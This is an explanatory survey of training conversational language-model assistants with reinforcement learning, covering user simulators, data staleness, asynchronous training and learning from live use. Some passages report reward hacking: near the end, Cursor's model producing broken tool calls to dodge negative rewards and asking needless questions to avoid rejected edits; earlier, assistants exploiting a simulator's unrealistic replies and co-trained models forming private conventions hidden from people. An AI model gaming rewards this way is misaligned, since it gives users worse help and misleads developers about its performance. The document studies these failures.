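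The researchers blame the untuned simulator's tendency to accept wrong answers and to reveal the reference solution, which is in its prompt. For editing, revealing the solution is the more likely cause. The reward is the overlap between the final document and the reference, so it rises when the simulated user quotes the reference but not when the user approves a bad edit. A model trained this way could come to depend on help that the test user doesn't give.

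Tuning the simulator added 2.2 points on maths, which is about one standard error of that difference, so the gain could be due to chance. It added 8.5 points on editing, far more than chance variation would explain.

The tuning data came from Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, which played the user in 1,860 maths conversations and 16,028 editing conversations. The simulator learned to imitate that model, not people, although Wang and colleagues describe the method as grounding the simulator in human behaviour. Qwen3-235B also played the user in the final test and judged the maths answers. Tuning therefore made the simulated user in training more like the one in the test, which would help test results whether or not either resembled a person.

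Qwen3-235B also played the user in the recorded histories, so the user behaves similarly in those and with the tuned simulator. Comparing these two is the better test of fresh histories. Fresh histories with the tuned simulator added 6.5 points on maths, well beyond the variation between runs, and 0.8 points on editing, which could be chance.

### Trained assistants meet 283 people

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested their assistants with people. They trained several copies of the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO, using the same judge models for the reward and changing only the simulated user. All the simulators in the main experiment came from one 14-billion-parameter model:

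- The basic role-playing user follows a prompt and writes every message, including the opening one.
- The second role-playing user starts from a real person's opening message and writes the rest.
- The third also receives a randomly chosen character, such as an impatient user or one who makes many typing errors.
- The human-trained user starts from a real opening message too, but it has learned to imitate the users in about 269,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT.

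In the study with people, 283 participants worked on a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing. In each of at least five rounds, they saw responses from two assistants and chose the better one. The assistant trained with the basic role-playing user won 50.6% of comparisons with the starting model (95% confidence interval 46.5% to 54.9%), and the assistant trained with the human-trained user won 58.1% (54.3% to 61.8%). When the two trained assistants were compared with each other, the one trained with the human-trained user won 57.3% of the time.

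During training with the basic role-playing simulated user, the first assistant's score from the judge models rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but people noticed no overall improvement. When tested with the human-trained simulated user instead, the same assistant scored 72.9, while the assistant that had trained with that user scored 82.5.

After each choice, the conversation continued from the response the participant preferred, so both assistants worked from a shared history that each had partly written. This makes each round's comparison fair, but when an assistant went wrong, its rival's responses helped it, so the study doesn't measure how either would handle a whole conversation alone.

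The study with people also compared only the least and most realistic simulators, which differ in their opening messages as well as their replies. A test on WildBench helps to separate the effects of these two differences. WildBench consists of 1,024 difficult requests from real WildChat conversations, each with a checklist for judging the response.

| Training | Checklist items satisfied (%) | Wins against the starting model (%) |
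|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 51.1 | – |
| Basic role-playing user | 53.6 | 55.4 |
| Role-playing with real opening messages | 56.6 | 59.9 |
| Real opening messages and varied characters | 57.7 | 61.3 |
| Human-trained user | 61.5 | 68.4 |
| Recorded human conversations | 61.0 | 67.9 |

The human-trained simulated user gave a 7.9-point advantage over the basic role-playing user in checklist items satisfied. Real opening messages alone account for 3.0 of those points, which a developer can gain without training a simulator. The remaining 4.9 points are a large gap, but WildBench and the simulator's training data come from the same collection of conversations, so the benchmark may overstate the benefit for other groups of users.

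Using a larger model for role-playing made little difference. When a newer 32-billion-parameter model replaced the simulator in the third role-playing condition, the share of satisfied items rose from 57.7% to 59.2%, and the new assistant did not win significantly more comparisons. Simulators trained on human messages did benefit from size, with 60.7% of items satisfied at 7 billion parameters, 61.5% at 14 billion and 64.8% at 32 billion. A more capable model may write more fluently without writing more like a user, whereas a larger model trained on human messages can imitate them more closely.

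Realistic replies mattered most on tasks with no single right answer. In creative writing, the assistant trained with the human-trained simulator satisfied 12.9 percentage points more of the checklist items than the one trained with basic role-playing. The two did not differ significantly on maths or coding. The first assistant's lead over one trained by role-playing with real openings grew in longer conversations when the human-trained simulator played the user, but stayed about the same when the role-playing simulator did.

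### The same human conversations without a simulator

The last row of the table comes from an appendix in which Suh and colleagues trained an assistant without a simulated user. They cut each WildChat conversation at every response, had the current model write a new response, and used the same judges to score only that response. The user's messages were all real, but GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 had written the earlier responses.

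This assistant beat all three assistants trained by role-playing, winning 63.0%, 57.3% and 57.9% of the comparisons. It tied with the assistant trained with the human-trained user, winning 49.3%. For a developer who has logs of real conversations, prompting a model to play the user was therefore worse than using the logs directly.

The tie is harder to interpret because WildBench tests a single response to a recorded history, the same setup used in training on recorded conversations. It therefore doesn't reward an early question that leads to a better answer later. In full conversations, the assistant trained with the human-trained simulated user scored higher with all five simulators tested, by 0.9 to 2.2 points out of 100.

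Results for role-playing were also mixed in those simulated conversations. With two of the role-playing simulators, the best assistant trained by role-playing did slightly better than the one trained on recorded conversations, by 1.0 and 0.3 points. It did worse with the other three, including by 4.1 points with a simulator trained on later WildChat conversations that neither assistant had encountered.

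The comparison can't isolate the effect of recorded histories, because training on them also used a single-round objective. The participants never tried the assistant trained this way. It remains unknown whether people would prefer an assistant trained with a good simulator to one trained directly on the conversations used to build that simulator.

### What simulated users get wrong

Simulators can make a task look easier or harder than it is with real people. *MIMESIS* reports results for a single GPT-5.5 agent on τ-bench, which tests whether an agent can use tools to meet a user's request. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of interactions with real people, 82.4% to 84.4% with three leading commercial models playing the user, and only about 48% with two small open models. Simulators trained to play the user came closer, giving success rates within 10.3 percentage points of the rate with people.

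An agent trained only with very helpful users gets little practice in asking for missing information. The *MIMESIS* simulator was therefore trained on people's messages and their own explanations for writing them. It was also trained to imitate 13 difficult habits seen in real conversations, such as changing the requirements bit by bit or refusing to clarify a request.

A simulator can match the difficulty of a task without behaving like real users. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) compared 24 simulators with real users in WildChat in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*. They gave each simulator the goals from 5,000 real conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing. A language model then described how each real or simulated user made requests, gave background and reacted to answers. The researchers sorted these descriptions into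 500 types and measured how much the share of each type differed between the two groups.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how much two sets of shares differ, and is 0 when they are identical. The best simulator for coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.246, compared with 0.028 between two groups of real users. On writing, it scored 0.466, compared with 0.020 between the groups of real users. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on human messages did better on writing, at 0.411, although its training data overlapped with the test.

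The programmers Gemini simulated rejected solutions and pointed out errors much as real ones do. But they rarely sent short, commanding messages, and they thanked the assistant and said goodbye far more often than real users did. Choosing at random between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 as the simulator for each conversation lowered the divergence on coding to 0.226, which closed only about a tenth of the gap to real users.

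Part of the measured gap between real and simulated users may come from the assistants they talked to. The real users talked to older OpenAI models and the simulated users talked to Qwen3.5, and people might send fewer short commands to an assistant that needs less correction. The comparison between two groups of real users can't show this effect because both groups used the older models.

### A simulator that knows how the conversation ends

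A simulator can make larger errors when its training ties its behavior to the assistant in the logged conversations. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) studies simulators that take instructions about what kind of user to be. A common way to train one is to label a complete logged conversation, for example with "the user becomes frustrated", and teach the simulator to write each user message given that label. But the old assistant may have caused the frustration, so the same label can produce a frustrated user even when a new assistant has done nothing wrong.

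They illustrate the problem with a shop that recommends one of two items. Customers buy the good item 80% of the times it is recommended and the poor item 20%. The old assistant recommended each equally often, so half the logged conversations end in a purchase. A simulator trained with the label "purchase" or "no purchase" is then given each label half the time, and its users buy or don't buy to match the label. A new assistant that always recommends the good item should sell to 80% of customers, but the simulation still shows 50%.

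Tennenholtz and colleagues focus on testing, but such a simulator would be even worse for training. A simulated user labeled "purchase" buys whichever item is recommended, and one labeled "no purchase" buys neither. Both recommendations therefore earn the same average reward, so reinforcement learning does not favor the good one.

One study used records of people shopping for footwear with assistants that differed in style. It trained user simulators on nine of the assistants and tested them with four others, one of which was extremely brief. With the brief assistant, real users wrote an average of 11.7 words per message and expressed negative feelings in 11.9% of cases. The standard simulator averaged 25.4 words per message and expressed negative feelings in 26.8% of cases.

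The error also grew with the number of rounds. Across the four new assistants, the total number of words a user wrote varied more between simulated conversations than between real ones. The variance was 1.76 times the real value in two-round conversations and 4.89 times in five-round conversations.

Tennenholtz and colleagues propose three remedies. The first is to limit the label to what was true before the conversation, such as the user's patience. The second is to have the simulator write a new description of the user's mood and aims in each round, based only on what has happened so far. The third is to give the simulator a description of the assistant it will talk to. Round-by-round descriptions alone reduced the variance ratio for five rounds from 4.89 to 1.35. Adding a description of the assistant reduced it to 1.02, and the simulated users' messages to the brief assistant then averaged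 11.8 words.

Milder forms of this bias are easy to overlook. Suh and colleagues gave their simulators a summary of the user's goal, which a language model wrote after reading the whole original conversation. People usually have a goal before they begin, but such a summary may also include a request they thought of only because of something the old assistant wrote.

Even a simulator without labels can fail on conversation histories absent from its training data. Suh and colleagues warn that an assistant may steer conversations towards such histories during training and exploit the simulator's unrealistic replies. They suggest simulating only a few rounds from a point in a real conversation, which limits how far errors can build up but misses benefits that take longer to appear. *CollabLLM* makes the same compromise with its two-round simulations. Another suggestion is to periodically collect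 new human conversations with the trained assistant and retrain the simulator on them, which resembles DAgger with users in place of the expert.

Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, also use round-by-round descriptions to score the assistant. Before each message, their simulator writes a private thought and rates the assistant's last response from 1 to 5. Training an assistant on these ratings worked about as well as using a separate judge model. The simulator learned to rate responses from WildChat conversations annotated by Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the ratings reflect one model's interpretation of how users felt. Because the simulator supplies both the replies and the score, the assistant could learn to produce a type of response that the simulator rates too highly, with no separate judge to detect the error.

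### Why a more difficult user may not help

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Not Every User Says It All* that training a model with unclear users was not enough to prepare it for realistic users who are unclear. They hid parts of a simulated user's replies from the agent. Each sentence had up to a 40% chance of being replaced with the word "inaudible". Nothing else changed, including the user's goals, the user's knowledge and the reward.

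They trained 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 agents with GRPO and tested them on retail tasks from τ²-bench and on ToolWOZ, a set of booking tasks.

| Success (%) | τ²-bench, full replies | τ²-bench, 40% hidden | ToolWOZ, full replies | ToolWOZ, 40% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with full replies | 53.9 | 41.2 | 85.5 | 74.6 |
| Trained with 40% hidden | 47.1 | 39.2 | 85.9 | 74.8 |

Training with sentences hidden in the user's replies gave no advantage when sentences were also hidden in the test, and on τ²-bench it seems to have lowered the score by several points when the replies were full. Mixing the two kinds of user or making the user gradually less clear didn't help beyond the noise either. These results are compatible with Theorem 3.2, which limits the harm from a mismatch but does not imply that removing the mismatch will help.

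Credit assignment offers a partial explanation. If the agent loses the user's date in the second round and the booking fails, GRPO discourages the agent's good responses along with its bad ones. Bao and colleagues' method, STAGPO, has the agent keep a written record of what the task requires and what is missing. STAGPO then compares responses from different conversations that had reached a similar point.

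A 2-billion-parameter agent trained with STAGPO on ToolWOZ with 40% of sentences hidden succeeded in 76.8% of tests under the same conditions, compared with 72.0% for GRPO. Unlike the GRPO agent, the STAGPO agent first had a short stage of supervised training. But another method with the same first stage reached only 57.9%, so that stage can't explain the gain by itself.

Hiding sentences captures only a narrow part of how real users behave. Suh and colleagues' simulator, which was trained on human data, changed what users asked for, how they reacted and when they gave up, and the assistants trained with it did benefit. Bao and colleagues' work shows that difficulty alone does not make a simulator useful.

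### Opponents that change

The bounds for dialogue assume that the other side follows the same rule throughout. This assumption fails when the other side is also a model in training, such as an opponent in a debate or a critic that comments on drafts. Both sides' logged replies then go out of date, and the difference between logged and current histories can grow in each round by ε_i, for the change in the model, plus δ_i, which now stands for the change in its partner.

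Rock-paper-scissors shows how an opponent who adapts can do more than add noise. Suppose a recorded opponent played rock in half its games and paper and scissors in a quarter each. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, a player who always chooses paper earns an average of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 per game, the most any strategy can earn against this opponent. But a new opponent who notices the habit will always choose scissors, and the player will then lose every game.

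The log contains every possible move by both sides, and the player can calculate the exact payoff for each pair of moves, so coverage is not the problem. More games against the same opponent would only confirm that paper is best. A player who chooses each move with probability one third earns 0 on average against any opponent, but gives up the average of 0.25 that paper would earn against the recorded one.

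Fresh games don't automatically solve the problem either. If each player always switches to the best answer to the other's latest strategy, paper leads to scissors, scissors to rock, and rock back to paper, without end. If they instead respond to the average of all the opponent's past play, their own average gradually approaches playing each move a third of the time. Old opponents are therefore still useful, but for conversations the developer has to store the opponent models themselves, because a transcript can't supply replies to new arguments.

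In a debate between language models, the opponent's replies can also improve the training signal. In 2024, Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters on data from self-play, in which a model argues against a copy of itself about a long text and a judge model picks the winner. Judges answered questions about the text more accurately after the debaters had trained to win. The researchers found no such improvement for models trained to persuade a judge without an opponent.

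### Partners that learn to cooperate

Even when a partner is cooperative and doesn't exploit the model's habits, the two still have to work well together. In ACC-Collab, a method by Estornell and colleagues, one model learns to propose answers and another learns to criticise them. The trained pair outperformed earlier multi-model methods on a range of benchmarks. MAPoRL, introduced by Park and colleagues in 2025, trains several models together on the outcome of a shared discussion. They found that training a single model alone was not enough to produce effective collaboration, whereas joint training improved collaboration, including on subjects outside the training data.

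Two models that train together can develop a private convention, for example that a critic's silence about a step means the step is wrong. The pair may do very well with it, but a person who joins the conversation won't know it. Suh and colleagues point to this risk when they discuss earlier work on Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. Agents that had adapted to each other could fail with people, while agents that trained with an imitation of human players learned to coordinate with real ones. If the model will eventually work with people, a frozen partner based on human behaviour can therefore be a better choice than a partner that keeps learning.

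A frozen partner still has habits of its own, so developers should also test the model with partners it did not train with. *MIMESIS* reports such a test, in which developers trained agents in eight environments with either the frozen *MIMESIS* simulator or GPT-5.5 as the user. The agents trained with *MIMESIS* did better with all nine simulators that neither group had trained with. This makes it less likely that they had only learned one simulator's habits, though the nine test users were all models too.

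An agent's advantage with the partner it trained with can also disappear as training continues. In a small exploratory study, Bao and colleagues trained one agent with a 20-billion-parameter simulated user and another with a 120-billion-parameter one. After four passes through the training tasks, each agent did better with its own simulator, by 3.9 and 8.8 points, but after eight passes each did better with the other's.

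## How old the data can be, and what fresh data costs

The staleness of a conversation is the number of updates the model has had since the version that generated it. A developer has to decide how much staleness to accept. Two methods fall between using a fixed dataset and always generating conversations with the newest weights. The developer can refresh the data a few times in large batches, as in RISE, or use asynchronous training, in which generation runs alongside training and stays a few updates behind.

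### The cost of 128,000 responses

Suppose a training run has 200 updates, and each uses 128 conversations of five rounds. The model has to write 200 · 128 · 5 = 128,000 responses. Generating the conversations in advance reduces this number only if training reuses them. If training goes through the same set four times, the model writes only 32,000 responses.

Fixed data also save time, because the developer can generate all the conversations without waiting for the model to train. Suppose the hardware can run 128 conversations at once, an average conversation takes 2 minutes, and the slowest in each batch of 128 takes 10 minutes. Generation time then depends on how current the data must be.

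| Schedule | Greatest age of the data (updates) | Time spent generating |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed set | 199 | 6.7 hours |
| New set every 50 updates | 49 | About 7 hours |
| Generation alongside training | About 5 | 6.7 hours, overlapping with training |
| Newest weights only | 0 | 33.3 hours |

All four schedules produce 128,000 responses. The last takes five times as long because each of its 200 batches has to wait for a ten-minute conversation. More hardware wouldn't shorten that wait, since all 128 conversations already run at once. It would help with the fixed set, where twice the hardware would halve the time.

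Fresh data from a simulated user also requires up to 128,000 replies for 128,000 responses, and the simulator has to stay available throughout training. With a fixed dataset, a developer can shut the simulator down after collecting the data. DRIFT and prefix replay both saved time by collecting conversations in advance, and prefix replay needed no tools during training.

### How asynchronous training works

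Most large training systems still collect a full batch with one version of the model before training on it, according to *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026). In the example above, this leaves the generating hardware busy only 20% of the time, because the average conversation ends after 2 of the 10 minutes. Coding agents have the same problem, since one attempt may be installing a software package while another finishes quickly, according to conference organiser AI Engineer's page on a 2025 talk by the code editor company Cursor.

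The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), on a language model trained to use tools, describes an asynchronous system that works as follows:

1. One group of processors generates conversations continuously and puts the finished ones in a buffer.
2. When the buffer holds enough conversations for a batch, a second group of processors trains on them.
3. After the update, the system briefly pauses the unfinished conversations and copies the new weights to the generating processors.
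4. Those processors recompute their internal record of each unfinished conversation with the new weights and continue from where it stopped.
5. Training ignores any tokens that are too old but still uses the rest of the conversation.

Several versions of the model can therefore write parts of the same conversation. In the worked example, the model is updated every two minutes, so by the end of a ten-minute conversation the first response is about five updates old. Long conversations contain the oldest data, and they also have the most rounds in which an early difference can grow.

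A developer can avoid this by starting more conversations than needed and dropping the slowest, but the training data then includes fewer of the tasks that need many rounds. *DORA* (2026) instead lets several versions of the model generate at the same time, so that a long conversation doesn't have to change versions halfway through. Even a system that drops nothing favours short conversations at the start, because they finish first. The Solar Open 2 developers therefore generate several batches' worth of conversations before the first update, so that the long ones have time to finish.

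Finished conversations keep aging while they wait in the buffer. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates this waiting time from the model updates that happen during generation. A strict age limit keeps the data close to the current model but can force generation or training to pause. The paper's method discards some surplus conversations before training, using a score that counts waiting time in full and adjusts the rest of their age for how far the model has drifted.

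### Correcting for older data

PPO and GRPO compare each token's probability under the current model with its probability under an older version:

ρ = π_current(token | history) / π_old(token | history)

They then maximise the average of

min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where A is the advantage and clip keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2 and a positive advantage, the objective stops rising once the token is 1.2 times as likely as it was under the older version. With a negative advantage, it stops once the token is 0.8 times as likely. Clipping therefore prevents a batch from pushing the model too far. If the data are so old that ρ is already 1.5 before the update, a token with a positive advantage has no effect on training at all.

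Clipping each token's probability ratio separately can miss a large change in the probability of the whole conversation. If each of 1,000 tokens has become 1% more likely, every ratio is 1.01, which is within the clipping limit, but the whole conversation is about 21,000 times as likely. *RTPO* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) argues that clipping therefore can't correct for drift in long conversations. Weighting by the ratio for the whole conversation would correct for it exactly, but that weight is too noisy to use.

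*Rollout Correction* (Li, 2025), a guide to the open-source training library verl, describes two other ways to limit the effect of extreme ratios. Truncation caps the weights, so a token with a ratio of 3 gets a weight of 2 if the cap is 2. This keeps all the data but leaves some bias. Rejection removes tokens or whole conversations whose ratios fall outside a chosen range, which leaves less data to learn from.

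If rejection required the product of a conversation's token ratios to stay between 0.5 and 2, long conversations would rarely pass. A conversation of 1,000 tokens reaches the upper limit when its tokens are on average just 0.07% more likely. The library can also test the geometric mean of the ratios, which doesn't grow with length.

Even with the right weight on each response, the reward may be out of date. Suppose an old version of a tutoring model asks a good question and then wastes the student's answer. The question gets a low score, although the current model might have used the answer well. *COPC* (2026) calls this advantage staleness and reduces it by also using clipped ratios to weight what happened after each response. On maths with tools and on search, its asynchronous training was 1.7 times as fast per update as synchronous PPO and improved performance.

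### When the model's own current data don't match

Data generated with the newest weights can still be off-policy. Developers often generate text with software built for speed and train with different software, and the two may round numbers differently. The same weights then give slightly different probabilities for the same token.

Li warns that many training programs ignore this. They compute π_old with the training software and assume the text came from that distribution, when it came from the generating software's. Li blames this mistake for training runs that collapse. One solution is to keep three sets of probabilities: those from generation, those from the training software before the update, and those of the model as it changes. An importance weight corrects for the difference between the first two, and clipping limits the change from the second to the third. Another solution uses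 the recorded probabilities from generation as π_old, which takes less compute because the model doesn't have to run over the text again.

The conversation history can also differ between generation and training. Qwen3 models write out their reasoning before each response, and their standard template removes it before the next round to save space. If the training software joins the complete outputs into one transcript, it trains later responses on a history that the model didn't have when it wrote them. For example, a tutoring model might note in its first-round reasoning that the student has confused days with weeks. The note is gone when the model writes its third response, but the training transcript includes it.

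The RTPO paper measured the effect as the ratio of each token's probability during training to its probability during generation. In maths tasks with GRPO, the average ratio was 0.89 at first and 0.97 after 30 updates. In search tasks, it rose only from about 0.80 to 0.83 after 14 updates. Small differences multiply across tokens. At a ratio of 0.89 per token, a 100-token response is less than one hundred-thousandth as likely in training as it was when the model wrote it, and at 0.97 it is about one twentieth as likely.

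The remedy is to store the exact history the model saw in each round and train on that. RTPO does this, and its ratio stayed at 1.0. It also averaged 61.7% on eight maths and question-answering tests, compared with 53.7% for GRPO, which makes its score 15% higher. The 21.5% improvement that Li and colleagues report is the difference between the two methods' percentage gains over the untrained model. But RTPO also changes how training assigns credit to each round, so the whole gain can't be attributed to matching histories.

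Removing the reasoning may do more harm than the mismatch it causes, possibly because the model needs its earlier reasoning. In another experiment, both generation and training used full histories, and SeeUPO, an earlier method, scored 73.3% on AIME 2024 and 53.3% on AIME 2025 with a 4-billion-parameter model. With shortened histories in generation, it scored 20.0% and 23.3% with an 8-billion-parameter model. Each test has only 30 problems, but these gaps are too large to be chance.

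### How much harm staleness does

RTPO also avoids old data by training the rounds in reverse order:

1. The model holds a complete conversation, and the developer saves the state of the environment before each round.
2. Starting from the last round, the current model writes several new responses to the same history and continues each to the end of the conversation.
3. Training compares the final rewards and updates the model on its responses in that round only.
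4. The developer copies the new weights to the generating software and repeats the process one round earlier.

Every continuation therefore comes from the newest weights, although the histories come from the model version that generated the original conversation. As in REFUEL, the compared responses share a history, so a difference in reward can't come from earlier rounds. This method requires generating a lot of extra text. In a five-round conversation, continuing once from every round generates 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 15 rounds, but training uses only five of them. The environment must also be able to return to a saved state.

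To measure the benefit of current continuations, the researchers trained a second version that reused continuations from the initial conversations and corrected them with limited whole-conversation weights. They tested both versions on difficult search questions. Using current continuations raised the number of correct answers from 24 to 30 out of 103 on GAIA, from 8 to 15 out of 100 on XBench, and from 12 to 19 out of 200 on WebWalkerQA. It lowered the number from 261 to 254 out of 2,096 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions.

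None of the three gains is clearly larger than chance would produce, though together they amount to 5 percentage points, about twice the standard error. The researchers suggest that current data matter more on the first three tests because those tests need longer searches. However, the comparison measures the combined effect of old continuations and a crude correction for them. Ordinary asynchronous training, with ratios for individual tokens, might have done better than the second version.

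Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *T2PO*, reached a more reassuring conclusion about staleness. Their method stops a model's reasoning when its uncertainty levels off and regenerates rounds that seem to add little. They trained it on WebShop and estimated the lag between generation and training, in updates, as

δ ≈ (B · n · K) / U

where B is the number of tasks in a batch, n the number of conversations per task, K the average number of rounds per conversation and U the size of each update. They then varied B and n while keeping U fixed.

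| Tasks per batch | Conversations per task | Estimated lag compared with the first row | Success on WebShop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 1 | 81.0 |
| 8 | 16 | 2 | 81.4 |
| 16 | 8 | 2 | 81.6 |

Success was slightly higher with twice the estimated lag, and the researchers concluded that staleness did little harm in practice. But a factor of two is a narrow range, and the test didn't include a run with no lag. If all three runs collected the same number of batches, the runs with more conversations per batch also had more total updates, which could hide some harm. The amount of lag is also uncertain, because generation overlaps with training in the description of the method but is synchronous in the list of settings.

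The test results for RTPO and T2PO are compatible because the two models saw different amounts of history. In WebShop, the T2PO model saw only the two most recent rounds, and each round was a separate training example. An unusual early action therefore soon dropped out of the model's input, although its effect on the shop remained. The RTPO model searched for up to six rounds and kept the earlier tool calls and results in its history. A developer can't tell from either test whether a lag of four updates is safe and a lag of 16 is not.

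To measure that, researchers would have to vary the lag over a wide range and keep everything else the same. The lag should also be realistic. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests both fixed delays and delays that depend on response length. Length-dependent delays are closer to real asynchronous training, in which the oldest data come mostly from the tasks that take longest.

Fresh data don't guarantee stable training either. In a small test on 30 airline customer-service tasks, the RTPO model's success rate during training reached 56.3% after 40 updates, then fell to 40.6% after 50. Li and colleagues suggest that the model over-optimised on too few tasks, with rewards only for complete success.

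### Fresh data that are not on-policy

A developer can also generate data with the newest weights and still change it by choosing which responses to keep. *TSR* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2026) does this with a search during training. Its main version keeps two partial attempts at each task. In every round, the current model proposes four actions across the two attempts, the environment carries out all four, and the search keeps the two with the best results. The model then trains on the completed attempts with ordinary PPO or GRPO, and uses no search after training.

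These data are not stale, but they are off-policy. Suppose the model chooses the right move 20% of the time. At least one of four independent proposals will then be right 59% of the time. If the search always recognises the right move, that move appears about three times as often in the data as in the model's own behaviour. The usual ratio doesn't show this, because it compares two versions of the model on the same action. Before the update those versions are identical, so the ratio is 1 however strongly the search has selected the action.

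For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, this kind of off-policy data worked better than ordinary sampling.

| Training data | Sokoban (%) | FrozenLake (%) | WebShop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 43.7 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| Ordinary sampling, twice as many attempts | 44.8 | 49.5 | 72.1 |
| Search, about the same amount of generation as the second row | 52.3 | 60.7 | 85.3 |

In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Searching in every round lets the model abandon such an attempt early, while ordinary sampling continues it through the remaining rounds.

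Part of the gain came from extra information. The search ranked actions on FrozenLake by how close they brought the player to the goal, and on WebShop by signs of progress through the shop. When the developers used the same scores only to choose among complete attempts, success reached 55.6% on FrozenLake and 79.2% on WebShop, so the search itself added 5.1 and 6.1 points. Total training time was similar to ordinary sampling's on the two games, but rose from 5.3 to 7.5 hours on WebShop.

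Djuhera and colleagues found that too much selection was harmful on FrozenLake. They increased the number of partial attempts the search kept and the number of actions it tried, and measured the KL divergence between the search's choices and the model's own probabilities for the same candidate actions.

| Partial attempts kept | KL divergence per step | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 60.7 |
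| 5 | 0.05 | 61.3 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 60.9 |
| 20 | 0.31 | 53.8 |
| 30 | 0.48 | 45.1 |

With 30 partial attempts, the model did worse than with no search, despite using more computation. The drop may be due to luck in the search. The ice in FrozenLake is slippery, and a move goes in the intended direction only a third of the time. The search ranks moves by where the player ended up, so a wider search finds more lucky slips, which the trained model can't repeat. The researchers instead attribute the drop to data that had moved too far from the model for clipped updates to learn from, but clipping doesn't measure that distance, for the same reason that the ratio doesn't account for the selection.

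### Learning from live use

A company with a popular product can collect fresh conversations at little extra training cost, because its model already writes responses as part of the service and its users write the replies. Cursor has described training its coding model, Composer, this way, and what follows is mostly its own account. It points out that simulating a programmer's computer is much easier than simulating the programmer, and that learning from real users avoids a simulator's errors.

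Cursor records how people using its editor respond to the model's work, turns these records into rewards, trains the model on them and releases a new version as often as every five hours. The online course Daily Dose of DS dates this account to March 2026. Each cycle uses billions of tokens from real use, according to a summary on the news site daily.dev. Each version learns mostly from users' conversations with the previous one, so the data stay close to on-policy if the model changes little within a cycle.

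The company reports that after this training of Composer 1.5, users kept the model's edits 2.28% more often, sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages and waited 10.3% less time for a response. These changes are small. The rewards probably came from the same signals, so improvement in the first two was expected and is weak evidence that the code got better.

Cursor also found that the model learned to exploit the rewards. It sometimes produced broken tool calls, which let it avoid a negative reward. It also put off edits by asking unnecessary questions, presumably because users can't reject an edit the model hasn't made. *CollabLLM* rewarded questions for what they contributed to the finished work, but a reward based on rejected edits can score a useless question higher than a genuine attempt at the edit.

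When a model is updated frequently, it learns mainly from users' first impressions, because that feedback arrives soonest. A user may reject an edit within seconds but discover a subtle bug weeks later, when the model has already been through many more versions. The company can wait for the later feedback, but its training data will then be older.

Live use also makes it harder to compare responses. GRPO needs several attempts at the same task, and REFUEL and RTPO need several responses to the same history. A real user normally continues only one conversation, and the developer can't send that person back to an earlier round to try another response.
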